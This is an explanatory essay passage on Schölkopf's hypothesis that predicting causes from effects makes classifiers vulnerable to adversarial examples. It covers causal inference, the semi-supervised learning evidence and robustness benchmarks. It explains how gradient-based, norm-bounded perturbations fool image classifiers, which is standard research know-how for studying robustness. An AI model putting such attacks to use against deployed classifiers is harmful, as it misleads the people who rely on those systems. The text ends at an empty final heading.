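# Does predicting causes from effects make classifiers vulnerable to adversarial examples?

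## Adversarial examples, and what it means to predict a cause from its effect

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, though a human would still give it the original label. A classifier may label a photograph of a panda correctly but mislabel a copy that looks identical. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported the effect in deep networks for image recognition in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the small change that most increased the network's error, and found that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data.

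Most explanations since then have located the fault in the network, for instance in its arithmetic or in how it learned. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Bernhard Schölkopf suggested that part of the problem is that classifiers predict causes from effects. An image is the effect of, for example, someone meaning to write a seven or a cat sitting in front of a camera, and the classifier has to infer that cause from the pixels. This idea combines adversarial robustness with causal inference, so explaining it requires a few definitions from each.

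### Measuring the change and the damage

Researchers usually measure the size of a change to an image by its norm, which is a single number. The most common choice is the max norm (ℓ∞), the largest change to any one pixel. Another is the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images when each is treated as a long list of numbers. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change whose norm stays within a limit, epsilon. Pixel brightness in an ordinary digital file runs from 0 to 255, so a max-norm limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range.

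Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used simple arithmetic to explain why changes of this size can matter. A very simple classifier might multiply each pixel by a weight, add up the products, and answer "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose, for illustration, that an image of a cat has 10,000 pixels, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the total is +2. An attacker moves each pixel by 0.03, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0003, but all 10,000 together lower it by 3, to −1, and the answer becomes "dog".

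In general the score moves by epsilon · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image, even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score in this example by only about 0.03, because its increases and decreases mostly cancel. This is why the definition requires a deliberate change.

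Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a logistic regression, a weighted sum of this sort, that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. An epsilon of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. Nearly all the pixels in MNIST, the collection of digits they used, are either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits even with an epsilon this large. A deep network is not a weighted sum, so the attacker uses the gradient, which measures how the network's error responds to each pixel, and shifts every pixel by epsilon in whichever direction raises the error. With an epsilon of 0.007, this changed how GoogLeNet, a large image network, classified a photograph.

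The effect does not require training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that convolutional networks, a standard design for images, have adversarial examples when their weights are random. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and some conditions on the layers' widths. For an input x with d pixels, the adversarial examples lie at an ℓ2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d, which for 10,000 pixels is about 1% of ‖x‖, up to a constant factor. A single step along the gradient is enough to find such an example.

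Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images it labels correctly under every perturbation within the limit. Researchers can't try every perturbation, and exact methods do not scale to networks of useful size, so they attack the classifier and measure the share of images it still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss perturbations that would cause errors. A weak attack can therefore make a fragile model look robust.

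RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests every model with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the previous ones failed to get misclassified. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the best model that Croce and colleagues listed had a clean accuracy of 92.23% and a robust accuracy of 66.58% at a max-norm epsilon of 8/255. AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its figures for 98 robust models in the same setting from the leaderboard.

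Croce and colleagues' benchmark excludes models with zero gradients, models with a random component and models that run an optimisation loop to classify. These features make standard attacks fail, often without making the model any harder to fool. The last exclusion covers classifiers that search for the cause that best reproduces an image. Testing their robustness takes an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the particular defence, and a weak attack can make such a model look more robust than it is.

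### Causes, effects and interventions

A probability distribution describes which values of two variables tend to occur together. A causal model adds which of them produces the other. In the two-variable version that Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, use, the cause takes its value first and the effect then follows from it:

effect := f(cause, noise)

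Here f is a fixed function, and the noise, which is independent of the cause, stands for everything else that influences the effect. The sign := is an assignment, as in a computer program, so the effect is computed from the cause and not the reverse. Together f and the noise determine the mechanism, p(effect | cause), which is the probability of each effect given its cause.

An intervention overrides one of these assignments from outside, for example by setting a variable to a constant. The notation do(x) marks the difference between setting x and merely observing it. Schölkopf's example is a set of weather stations, with altitude as the cause and average annual temperature as the effect. Suppose a station averages 2 °C. It probably stands high up, so p(altitude | temperature = 2) puts more weight on mountains than p(altitude) does. But if somebody chills the air around a valley station to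 2 °C, the station stays in the valley:

p(altitude | do(temperature = 2)) = p(altitude)

When predicting an effect from its cause, setting the cause to a value gives the same distribution over the effect as observing that value. A weather station moved to 2,000 metres should record about the same temperature as other stations at that altitude, so p(temperature | do(altitude = 2000)) equals p(temperature | altitude = 2000).

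The same asymmetry appears without an intervention, when the data come from a different place. Schölkopf imagines stations in Austria and Switzerland. The terrain differs between the two countries, so p(altitude) differs. High places are cold for the same physical reasons in both, so p(temperature | altitude) should be similar. A rule learned in Austria for predicting temperature from altitude therefore carries over to Switzerland, but the reverse rule, p(altitude | temperature), does not.

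An invented example shows why. Suppose that in both Austria and Switzerland, 90% of high stations and 10% of low ones are cold, but 20% of Austrian stations are high, compared with 60% of Swiss ones. Of every 100 Austrian stations, 18 are high and cold and 8 are low and cold, so a cold station is high with probability 18/26, or 69%. In Switzerland the counts are 54 and 4, and the probability is 93%. The mechanism from altitude to temperature is the same in both countries, but the reverse rule differs because it also depends on the share of stations that are high.

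Schölkopf and colleagues turn this into a general assumption, the independence of mechanisms, under which a mechanism neither changes with the distribution of its cause nor carries information about it. Real cases satisfy this only approximately. For example, p(temperature | altitude) differs between Switzerland and Kenya, because latitude also affects temperature and the two-variable model includes it only as part of the noise.

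### Causal prediction, anticausal prediction and confounding

A predictor takes an input x and predicts y. The prediction is causal if x causes y, so that the predictor goes from cause to effect as the causal mechanism does, and anticausal if y causes x, so that it goes from effect to cause.

Causal prediction infers an effect from its cause, as when we forecast from rain that the street will be wet or estimate a person's risk of lung cancer from how much they smoke. Looking for cancer in a scan is the reverse, anticausal prediction, because, as *Initial Results for Pairwise Causal Discovery Using Quantitative Information Flow* (2022) points out, images do not cause cancer. Reading a handwritten digit is also anticausal. In the account that Schölkopf and colleagues give, a person intends to write a 7, and the intention produces a hand movement, which produces the image. Kilbertus, Parascandolo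 and Schölkopf (2018), in *Generalization in anti-causal learning*, add that the label "7" is strictly a summary of many different brain states that are all intentions to write a 7. They also argue that anticausal tasks are everywhere in machine learning, from estimating a physical system's parameters from measurements to inferring people's sentiments from their behaviour.

The causal direction depends on how the data were produced, not on what the variables are called. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (2021) makes this point about language tasks. If an annotator reads a text and then labels it, the text is the cause and the label the effect, so predicting the label from the text is causal. If an author starts from a prompt and writes a text, predicting the prompt from the text is anticausal. The same question of direction arises for photographs that people label afterwards.

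A third possibility is confounding, where neither variable causes the other but another variable causes both. Across European countries, the number of storks correlates with the human birth rate. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Schölkopf notes that we cannot tell these cases apart by observing only the two variables, without further assumptions. In their 2012 paper, Schölkopf and colleagues grouped confounded tasks with anticausal ones because in both, p(y|x) may depend on the distribution of the inputs.

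### Two ways to build a classifier

Most image classifiers are discriminative: training fits them to output p(y|x) directly. This quantity is the posterior, the probability of each label once the input is known. A generative classifier takes a longer route. It learns p(x|y) for each class, which for digits means a model of what 7s look like, another of what 3s look like, and so on. It then obtains the posterior from Bayes' rule:

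p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is how common each label is, regardless of the input, and p(x) is the sum of p(x|y′) p(y′) over all labels y′. Since p(x) is the same for every label, the classifier only has to find the label that maximizes p(x|y) p(y). In other words, it picks the class most likely to have produced the image, given how common each class is.

In the weather station example, Bayes' rule with x = "cold" and y = "high" gives an Austrian posterior of 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26, the same 69% as before. A generative classifier trained in Austria can be adapted to Switzerland by replacing only p(y) and keeping p(x|y). A discriminative classifier has learned the 69% directly, so it needs to be corrected or retrained.

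Causal and anticausal describe how x and y are related in the world, while discriminative and generative describe the model built for the task. In an anticausal task, p(x|y) is the mechanism, so a generative classifier models the mechanism first and then uses Bayes' rule to predict y. Schölkopf and colleagues recommended this approach for anticausal problems in 2012, for reasons unrelated to attacks. In a causal task, the discriminative model learns the mechanism. For images, the generative approach is also much harder, because a model of p(x|y) has to account for every pixel, including those that have no bearing on the label.

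### The direction hypothesis

The direction hypothesis is that anticausal prediction is a source of adversarial vulnerability and that causal prediction is less vulnerable. Schölkopf writes tentatively that for causal tasks adversarial examples "should be impossible, or at least harder to find".

If this hypothesis is right, some of the vulnerability comes from the task and would remain however well engineers trained a network to map pixels directly to labels. The remedy would be to classify images using a model of how they arise. If the hypothesis is wrong, generative classifiers have no inherent advantage in robustness, and better training is the place to focus. Training can reduce the vulnerability without changing the direction of prediction. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on adversarial examples as well as ordinary ones, its error rate on adversarial examples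 fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This result is compatible with the hypothesis, under which only part of the vulnerability comes from the direction of prediction.

The weighted sum is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, because epsilon · m · n doesn't depend on whether the inputs are causes or effects. If a model predicted an effect from 10,000 causes with the same weights, an attacker could shift its output just as easily. Daniely and Mehalel's random networks also have adversarial examples, though they haven't learned a task in either direction. A model that predicts effects from causes may resist attack because it has few inputs, so its resistance alone doesn't support the hypothesis. A fair comparison needs tasks in both directions with similar numbers of inputs, similar models and equally strong attacks.

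## 2010–2012: independence of cause and mechanism, and its first predictions

The independence of mechanisms combines a claim about influence, that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were, with a claim about information, that knowing one mechanism doesn't help anyone work out another. For example, a list of station altitudes doesn't help anyone work out how fast temperature falls with height. Schölkopf traces the claim about influence to the economist Haavelmo, who assumed in 1944 that changing one equation of a model leaves the rest intact. He describes his own group's contribution as joining this idea to the claim about information.

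He illustrates this with the Beuchet chair, two separate objects that look like a single chair from one particular viewpoint. We normally assume that our viewpoint is independent of the object we are looking at, and this is nearly always right. But anyone who photographs the two pieces from that viewpoint has chosen it using knowledge of the object, so the assumption fails and we mistakenly see a single chair.

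The principle can help tell cause from effect because it breaks a symmetry. By the rules of probability alone, the joint distribution of x and y splits equally well in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Suppose x causes y. Then p(x) and p(y|x) describe separate processes, and either can change alone, but p(y) and p(x|y) each depend on both processes. In the invented example of the weather stations, going from Austria to Switzerland changes only p(x), the share of high stations. This changes both p(y) and p(x|y), because the share of cold stations rises from 26% to 58% and a cold station becomes more likely to be high. Someone who thought that temperature caused altitude would have to believe that two separate processes had changed at once, by amounts that happened to leave p(y|x) unchanged.

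Janzing and Schölkopf defined "information" exactly using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Two mechanisms are independent if knowing the shortest description of one doesn't shorten the description of the other. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so any practical test needs a substitute.

### Why effects gather where the inverse is steep

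*Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2010) proposed a substitute that applies when one number determines another without noise. Here c is the cause and e is the effect, since x denotes a predictor's input. Both lie between 0 and 1, and e = f(c), where f is a smooth, strictly increasing function with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. The inverse function g recovers the cause from the effect, so an anticausal predictor has to learn g.

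The slope f′(c) is the factor by which f stretches or shrinks small differences near c. With a slope of 2, two causes 0.001 apart have effects 0.002 apart. The inverse undoes this, so its slope at the matching point is 1/f′(c), and therefore log g′(e) = −log f′(c). (Logarithms here are natural, and all integrals run from 0 to 1.)

Daniušis and colleagues expressed independence as a lack of correlation between the density of the cause, p(c), and the log slope of f:

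∫ p(c) log f′(c) dc = ∫ log f′(c) dc

The left side is the average log slope where the data lie, and the right side is the average over the whole interval. If they are equal, values of the cause do not tend overall to gather where f is steep or where it is flat. Daniušis and colleagues admit that justifying this condition is the most delicate part of their theory.

Now consider the same two averages for the inverse. Over the data, the average log slope of g is −∫ p(c) log f′(c) dc, which the condition turns into −∫ log f′(c) dc. Over the whole interval of effects it is −∫ f′(c) log f′(c) dc, because a short stretch of causes of length dc covers a stretch of effects of length f′(c) dc. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the covariance between the density of the effect and the log slope of the inverse:

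Cov(p(e), log g′(e)) = ∫ (f′(c) − 1) log f′(c) dc

Both factors in this integral are positive where the slope of f is above 1 and negative where it is below 1. Their product is therefore never negative, and the integral is zero only if the slope is 1 everywhere, meaning f(c) = c. For every other f, effects tend to be concentrated where the inverse is steep, because a flat part of f squeezes many causes into a narrow range of effects, which the inverse spreads out again.

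If the cause is uniform, so that p(c) = 1, and f(c) = c², the condition holds automatically. Half of the causes lie below 0.5, so half of the effects lie below 0.25, in the lowest quarter of the interval. The inverse is √e, whose slope 1/(2√e) is greater than 1 in exactly that quarter. Misreading an effect of 0.01 as 0.02 moves the inferred cause from 0.1 to 0.141, while the same error at 0.81 moves it only from 0.9 to 0.906.

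| Average log slope | Over the data | Over the whole interval |
|---|---|---|
| f(c) = c² | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| Its inverse, √e | +0.31 | −0.19 |

Jensen's inequality explains the signs. Since f rises from 0 to 1 over an interval of length 1, its average slope is 1. The logarithm is concave, so the average of the log slopes can't exceed the log of the average slope, which is log 1 = 0. The average log slope over the whole interval is therefore zero or negative for any such function, including the inverse, hence the −0.19. Under the independence condition, the average log slope of f is also negative over the data. The inverse has the opposite log slope at every data point, so its average over the data is positive. Converted back from logarithms, f typically shrinks small differences to about 74% of their size, and its inverse stretches them by a factor of about 1.36.

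Janzing, Steudel and colleagues (2014) explain this another way in *Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference*. Because the average slope of f is 1, f can have a slope of 10 or more on at most a tenth of the interval, but it can be flat on nearly all of it. So a cause chosen without regard to f will rarely land where f is very steep.

All of this depends on the independence condition. If f(c) is still c² but the density of the cause is 2c, causes are concentrated near 1, where f is steepest. The effects are then uniform, and the average log slope over the data is +0.19 for f and −0.19 for the inverse, so the asymmetry is reversed.

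Daniušis and colleagues saw the same failure in simulations. They used the asymmetry to guess which of two variables was the cause, picking the direction in which the average log slope was negative. In noiseless simulations with f(c) = c² and a cause concentrated near 1, the method was wrong in all 100 runs. With a more irregular f, it was right in 85% to 100% of runs, depending on the distribution of the cause, because the peaks of a density are unlikely to line up with every steep part of f. On 51 real pairs of variables with known directions, it was right 78% of the time. Using only water levels, it also identified the upstream city in 189 of 231 pairs of cities along the Rhine. So the condition seems to hold often enough in nature to be useful, but not always.

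### How far this is from an image classifier

The positive log slope means that the inverse magnifies small changes where the data lie. This resembles adversarial vulnerability, but the derivation covers only the one-dimensional case without noise, and its extensions don't go far enough to explain adversarial examples.

Daniušis and colleagues extended the method to cause and effect vectors that have the same number of entries and determine each other. The slope then becomes a determinant, which measures how much the function stretches volume. But an attacker needs only one direction in which the output changes quickly. A function that stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks another a hundredfold reduces area by a factor of ten but is very sensitive along the first direction.

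Labels are a more basic obstacle. A digit label takes ten values, and a function of ten separate values has no slope. A version of the method works for finite sets, but it requires causes and effects to correspond one-to-one. Digits and images don't, because countless different images show a 7.

That variety is noise in the causal model, and noise can remove the magnification. Schölkopf and colleagues' 2012 paper uses a simple example, for a different purpose, in which the effect is x = y + noise. Both y and the noise are uniform, for instance with y between −1 and 1 and the noise between −0.5 and 0.5. The average x for a given y rises with slope 1. The average y for a given x has slope 1 in the middle of the range but only ½ towards the ends, because part of an extreme x probably comes from the noise. With x and y in the same units, the anticausal rule is never steeper than the causal one.

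Daniušis and colleagues proved that their method finds the right direction when noise is limited and its distribution meets some conditions. *Analysis of cause-effect inference by comparing regression errors* (2018) develops a related condition for almost deterministic relations. But Janzing and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the noisy case was not yet well understood. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) restricts the method's practical use to relations with little noise and strong curvature.

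Nobody appears to have applied the slope result to image classifiers, not even the researchers who later used the independence of mechanisms to explain adversarial examples. Kilbertus and colleagues cite Daniušis and colleagues for the general principle but base their argument on the difficulty of inverting functions. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) discusses adversarial attacks but leaves open whether the large gradients belong to the function itself or are "a defect of the approximation". The slope result could be relevant only in the first case.

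### Two predictions for machine learning

In *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2011) used the principle to predict which learning problems should be easy or hard. They predicted that in a causal task, a model that has learned the mechanism should still be right under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs p(x) changes between training and use but p(y|x) does not. The Austrian rule for predicting temperature from altitude is one such model. Their example was gene splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin copies of a gene. DNA sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery is much the same, so a model that predicts splicing from the sequence should transfer between species.

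In an anticausal task, a change in p(x) could come from the distribution of the causes, p(y), or from the mechanism, p(x|y), and p(y|x) will generally change in either case. Adapting the model first requires finding out which has changed, and this takes further assumptions, such as additive Gaussian noise.

In 2012 Schölkopf and colleagues added a caveat to the causal case. The true mechanism, p(y|x), stays the same when the input distribution changes, but a model trained on limited data may have learned a simple function that fits well only where training inputs were common. It could therefore still fail on the new inputs.

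The more surprising prediction concerned semi-supervised learning, in which an algorithm trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, often because labels are expensive. The unlabelled inputs can improve only the estimate of p(x). If x causes y, p(x) contains no information about p(y|x), so the extra inputs should be useless. If y causes x, p(x) may contain such information, so they can help.

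Janzing and colleagues showed how to estimate the inverse of f, which predicts the cause from the effect, using only unlabelled effects. Their estimate at e is the share of effects that lie below e. In the example where f(c) = c² and the cause is uniform, this share is √e, which is exactly the inverse. Applying the same method to unlabelled causes gives the straight line c instead of c², so the unlabelled causes provide no information about f. When the cause isn't uniform, the estimate of the inverse is imperfect, but Janzing and colleagues proved that, under the independence condition and by their measure of error, it is never worse than the corresponding estimate of f. They offered this as a toy model, since noiseless invertible relations are rare in practice.

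The usual justifications for semi-supervised learning in classification already assume a link between p(x) and p(y|x). One is the cluster assumption, that inputs in the same cluster share a label. This is plausible if each label produces its own cluster of inputs, as when the intention to write a 7 produces similar images. The prediction is stronger for causal tasks than for anticausal ones. According to *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019), semi-supervised learning should be impossible in the causal direction but is possible only "in principle" in the anticausal direction.

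### The meta-analysis

Schölkopf recalls that he and Janzing finished the 2011 draft before the group checked the prediction against published results. This order counts in the principle's favour, because the prediction wasn't fitted to the results. The 2012 paper re-analyses three earlier comparisons of semi-supervised and supervised methods, and contains no new experiments.

Schölkopf and colleagues first sorted the data sets by causal direction. They called a data set anticausal or confounded if at least one input was an effect of the quantity to be predicted or shared a hidden cause with it. They called it causal if some inputs were causes and none was an effect or confounded, though in practice they accepted data sets where they believed the dependence was mainly causal. They labelled the rest unclear.

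The first comparison came from a 2006 textbook on semi-supervised learning and tested 11 semi-supervised methods on eight data sets, with 100 labelled examples from each. The methods didn't significantly improve accuracy on the only causal data set, but they helped on most of the anticausal or confounded ones. Schölkopf and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this. There were only eight data sets, and the semi-supervised methods were not extensions of the supervised ones, so the two differed in more than their use of unlabelled data. The semi-supervised methods had also learned from the test inputs, which might help regardless of the causal direction.

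The second comparison avoided some of these problems. It covered six ordinary classifiers and 26 data sets from the public UCI repository. Schölkopf and colleagues looked only at self-training, in which a classifier labels some of the unlabelled inputs and then trains on them. Without unlabelled inputs, self-training reduces to the original classifier, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the unlabelled inputs. Self-training reduced the error on several of the anticausal or confounded data sets, but didn't significantly reduce it on the three causal ones.

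The third comparison used regression, which predicts a number. This was a useful check because classification often pairs continuous inputs with discrete labels, and that difference might be mistaken for a causal one. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted the 31 data sets before they analysed the results. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal data sets (p = 0.0156 in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results), but usually made little improvement on the nine causal ones (p = 0.6523).

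The regression result is the strongest of the three, and 0.0156 is the lowest p-value that this test can give with seven data sets. But a high p-value on nine data sets doesn't establish that unlabelled data are useless there, and the analysis didn't directly test whether the two groups differed. The three comparisons contain only 13 causal data sets in total. The sorting was also subjective, as Schölkopf and colleagues say. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, notes that we often don't know whether an input is a cause or an effect, though medicine is easier because we can usually tell the causes of an illness from its symptoms.

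I would still call it a success for the principle, which led to a risky prediction that the available data supported. But it did not test adversarial robustness, because none of the three comparisons altered an input to make a model fail. They measured how much information p(x) gives about p(y|x), not how far a small change in x moves the prediction.

Later work has mostly built on the result. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) cites similar findings for language tasks. In *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models*, Moore, Shim and colleagues (2025) studied data in which some inputs cause the label and others are effects of it or relate to it in more complicated ways. Using both labelled and unlabelled data, they fitted a generative model that follows the causal graph, then used it to produce synthetic labelled examples for training a predictor. This improved predictions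 in their experiments on simulated and real data.

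## 2017–2019: the hypothesis that anticausal prediction makes classifiers vulnerable

The direction hypothesis goes back to "Causal learning", an invited talk Schölkopf gave at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2017. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, he cites this talk for the hypothesis and describes much of the article as a written-out version of his talks.

The published versions of the claim were no firmer. The abstract of Schölkopf's *Learning Causal Mechanisms*, an invited talk at ICLR 2018, states confidently that causal models are more robust to the changes that occur in real-world datasets. But these are changes like the move from Austria to Switzerland, which are not chosen to cause errors. Kilbertus and colleagues discussed adversarial attacks in a December 2018 paper for a NeurIPS workshop. They argued firmly that generalising to new situations requires a causal model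 against which a learner can check its guesses. They were more cautious about whether a learner can identify the true mechanism from data, and there they appealed to an "intuitive belief". In 2019 Schölkopf introduced the hypothesis with "One can hypothesize", and *Towards Causal Representation Learning* later kept only the weaker part, that adversarial examples should be harder to find.

### From interventions to attacks

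The argument has three steps:

1. An attack sets x from outside, bypassing the process that normally produces it. This makes it an intervention.
2. If x causes y, and nothing else influences both, then p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x). A model that has learned p(y|x) therefore has the right answer for the altered input as well.
3. If y causes x, altering x leaves y as it was. The relation between x and y in the training data doesn't hold for altered inputs, so a model that has learned p(y|x) may be wrong about them.

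In the Austrian weather station example, suppose someone chills the air around every station until all of them count as cold. The anticausal rule then gives each station a 69% chance of being high, but only 20% are, the same share as before. If someone instead moves every station up a mountain, the causal rule correctly predicts that 90% of them will be cold.

In *Causality*, a later set of lecture slides, Schölkopf uses his own audience to illustrate the difference between observing and intervening. He takes p(y|x) to be the probability that a participant in the course can get a paper accepted at NeurIPS, and p(y|do(x)) to be the probability that anyone could after being made to take part. Presumably p(y|do(x)) is lower, because people who choose such a course tend to be researchers already. This confounding shows why the second step needs the condition that nothing else influences both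 x and y.

In his 2019 article, Schölkopf describes adversarial examples as interventions optimised to expose the weakness of the anticausal p(y|x). He expects causal prediction to be more robust because mechanisms are properties of nature, so a model whose parts correspond to mechanisms should share some of their stability.

### An attack starts from a real image

The equation p(y|do(x)) = p(y) applies when someone sets x without regard to y, as when every station ends up cold. An attacker on an image classifier instead starts with an image that resulted from someone's intention to write a 7, and adds a small change chosen for that image. Almost all the effects of that intention remain in the image, so people can still read it. If the altered image carried no information about the label, the best guess among ten equally common digits would be right only 10% of the time.

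A closer comparison is to cool the air at each weather station by 0.1 °C. Temperature falls by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre of altitude, so a rule that infers altitude from temperature would be off by only about 15 metres, even though strictly speaking it no longer applies. So the argument from interventions shows that an attack can make an anticausal predictor wrong, but not that a tiny change can make it badly wrong, which is what makes adversarial examples surprising.

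The exact posterior can be very stable. Suppose each of two equally common classes, a and b, produces a single image plus camera noise. The noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each pixel, and the two noiseless images are an ℓ2 distance of 1 apart. For the noiseless image of class a, the odds in favour of a are e⁵⁰ to 1. If an attacker moves this image by 0.1 straight towards the other one, the odds are still e⁴⁰ to 1, and they become even only after a move of 0.5. This task is anticausal, yet a classifier that computed p(y|x) correctly would resist small perturbations.

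A network that changes its answer after a tiny perturbation has therefore learned something other than this posterior, at least for inputs unlike its training data. It may use features that predict the label only because of how the data was collected. Schölkopf recalls the legend of a network that seemed to recognise types of tank but had learned to recognise the weather or the time of day in the photographs. An attacker could fool such a network by changing the brightness of the sky. To explain adversarial examples, the direction hypothesis must include a reason why networks would make such mistakes more often, or more severely, when they predict causes from effects.

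Anticausal prediction even has an advantage here. Since outside changes to x don't reach y, any response to them is a mistake, and training can suppress it. In 2026, Saengkyongam, Gamella and colleagues used this idea in *Anti-Causal Domain Generalization* to make predictors robust to new environments. They estimate from unlabelled inputs how the environments differ, and penalise the predictor for reacting to these differences. This protects against changes that resemble those in the data, but an attacker can choose a change that has never occurred. Adversarial training deals with such changes by producing them deliberately. Schölkopf compares it to older methods that made classifiers invariant by training them on artificially altered examples.

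### What the causal direction guarantees

The second step of the argument is that p(y|x) stays correct when someone sets x. Schölkopf and colleagues warned in 2012 that this is true of the mechanism but not necessarily of a learned approximation to it. Schölkopf added in a 2019 article that adversarial examples don't come from the same distribution as the training data. If an input could never occur in the training distribution, observations alone don't determine p(y|x) at that input, however stable the mechanism is.

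For example, suppose the true mechanism is y := x₁, and a second input x₂ equals x₁ throughout the training data. The function 100x₁ − 99x₂ then fits every training example exactly. An attacker who raises x₁ by 0.01 and lowers x₂ by 0.01 changes its prediction by 1.99, while y changes by only 0.01. Few learners would choose these weights. One that penalizes large weights would give each input a weight of ½. That function also predicts the effect from its cause, but the same attack would leave its prediction unchanged, an error of just 0.01.

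The argument therefore depends on the learner's ability to identify the true mechanism, for which Kilbertus and colleagues appeal to intuition. That intuition is more plausible if mechanisms in nature tend to be simpler than their inverses. A learner that prefers simple functions would then have a better chance of finding them, and a simple function fitted in one region is more likely to hold in another. But this is a claim about which functions are easy to learn, and it doesn't follow from p(y|do(x)) = p(y|x).

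A second complication is that in a causal task the true y may change along with x, so a change in the prediction may be correct. In an image task, an attacker can rely on the label staying the same, so any change in the prediction is an error. Schölkopf's slides give predicting a protein from a messenger RNA sequence as an example of causal prediction. A one-letter change in such a sequence, from GAG to GUG, replaces one amino acid in the protein, which is the change that causes sickle-cell disease. A good predictor has to react to this small perturbation.

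So a fair test of a causal predictor compares its answer for the altered input with the effect that input would really have, rather than with the original label. By this standard, some apparent attacks are harmless. The predictor can also fail by giving the same answer when the true effect changes, an error that has no counterpart in the usual image tests.

Schölkopf says an attack should ideally change the classifier's answer as much as possible and a person's as little as possible. Nobody has an exact description of what people ignore, so researchers instead limit the norm of the change to the input, which he calls a crude approximation. It is reasonable for images when the limit, epsilon, is small. For a messenger RNA sequence, though, a limit of one changed letter would still allow changes that matter a great deal.

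His example of credit scoring shows how predicting from causes might help in practice. A lender uses applicants' current debt and address to predict whether they will repay a loan. Applicants can raise their scores by paying off debt, which probably makes them more likely to repay, or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, which probably doesn't. A score that uses only causes of repayment is harder to manipulate, because most applicants who improve it have become more likely to repay.

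This works only against people who change the cause itself, not just the record of it. An applicant who understates their debt on the form changes the model's input but not the debt, so their chance of repaying stays the same. The figure on the form is an effect of the debt, so the lender is relying on an effect after all. Attacks that edit a model's input file also change only the record. If someone changes a station's altitude in a database from 500 to 2,000 metres, the station doesn't get colder, and even a perfect model of how altitude affects temperature will predict the wrong temperature.

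### Why going backwards might be fragile

The argument from interventions does not explain why small changes should have large effects. Kilbertus and colleagues offer several analogies that might explain this, from problems in which recovering a cause is harder than producing its effect.

Inverse problems in physics and engineering are the closest analogy to anticausal prediction. Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if it has no solution, has more than one, or has a solution that doesn't change continuously with the data. Removing the blur from a photograph is a standard example. A lens that is out of focus might reduce the finest details to 1% of their contrast, so restoring them means multiplying them by 100. An error of 0.005 in the blurred image, too small to see, then becomes an error of 0.5 in the restored one, which is the kind of magnification that adversarial examples show.

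All three conditions can fail for images. A scan with altered pixels may have no exact cause, because no pen stroke could have produced it. A hastily written mark may be a 1 or a 7, so its cause isn't unique. And if a method tries to recover every detail of the pen's movement, its answer may depend heavily on noise. But classifying an image is easier than restoring a photograph, because a classifier needs only the label, which may be stable even when the details aren't. For example, people can often read a blurred number plate without being able to reconstruct the edges of its digits.

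The second analogy is to one-way functions in cryptography, which are easy to compute but impractical to invert. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but multiplication of large prime numbers is the usual candidate. As a small example, multiplying 101 by 103 to get 10,403 is easy, but finding the factors of 10,403 takes some searching. The inverse can also be unstable, since the neighbouring number 10,402 has entirely different factors (2 × 7 × 743).

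The analogy is weaker as an explanation of adversarial examples, because being hard to invert is a different property from being sensitive to small changes. Cryptographic hash functions are meant to be hard to invert, but changing one character of the input also typically changes about half of the bits in the output. Weather is also sensitive in the causal direction, since small differences in today's conditions can grow into large differences two weeks later. A perfect causal model would be right to react strongly to these differences, but a learned one that is slightly wrong about the conditions or the mechanism could be very wrong about the result.

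The third comparison is with search problems in the class NP, where checking a proposed solution is quick but finding one may take a very long time. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute, even if solving it took an hour. Similarly, someone who has a model of how causes produce images can check a proposed cause by generating its image and comparing it with the one they have. Kilbertus and colleagues build on this comparison because it suggests that a classifier should search for causes and check them instead of computing the answer in one pass. They offer the link to NP only as an analogy, though earlier in 2018 other researchers had begun to prove theorems about how much computation robust classification requires.

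Anticausal classifiers can work well even if inverting mechanisms is hard. Schölkopf attributes the successes of machine learning to large data sets, flexible models, fast computers and test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. When the distributions match, p(y|x) is the same in training and in use, whichever variable is the cause, and statistical theory guarantees that some algorithms approach the lowest achievable error as the data grow. A problem that is hard in the worst case can also be easy in the cases that usually occur. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise think that current methods fail mostly when the distributions differ. Their view is therefore compatible with high clean accuracy, and predicts trouble only when someone moves the inputs away from the training distribution.

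### Searching for a cause that reproduces the image

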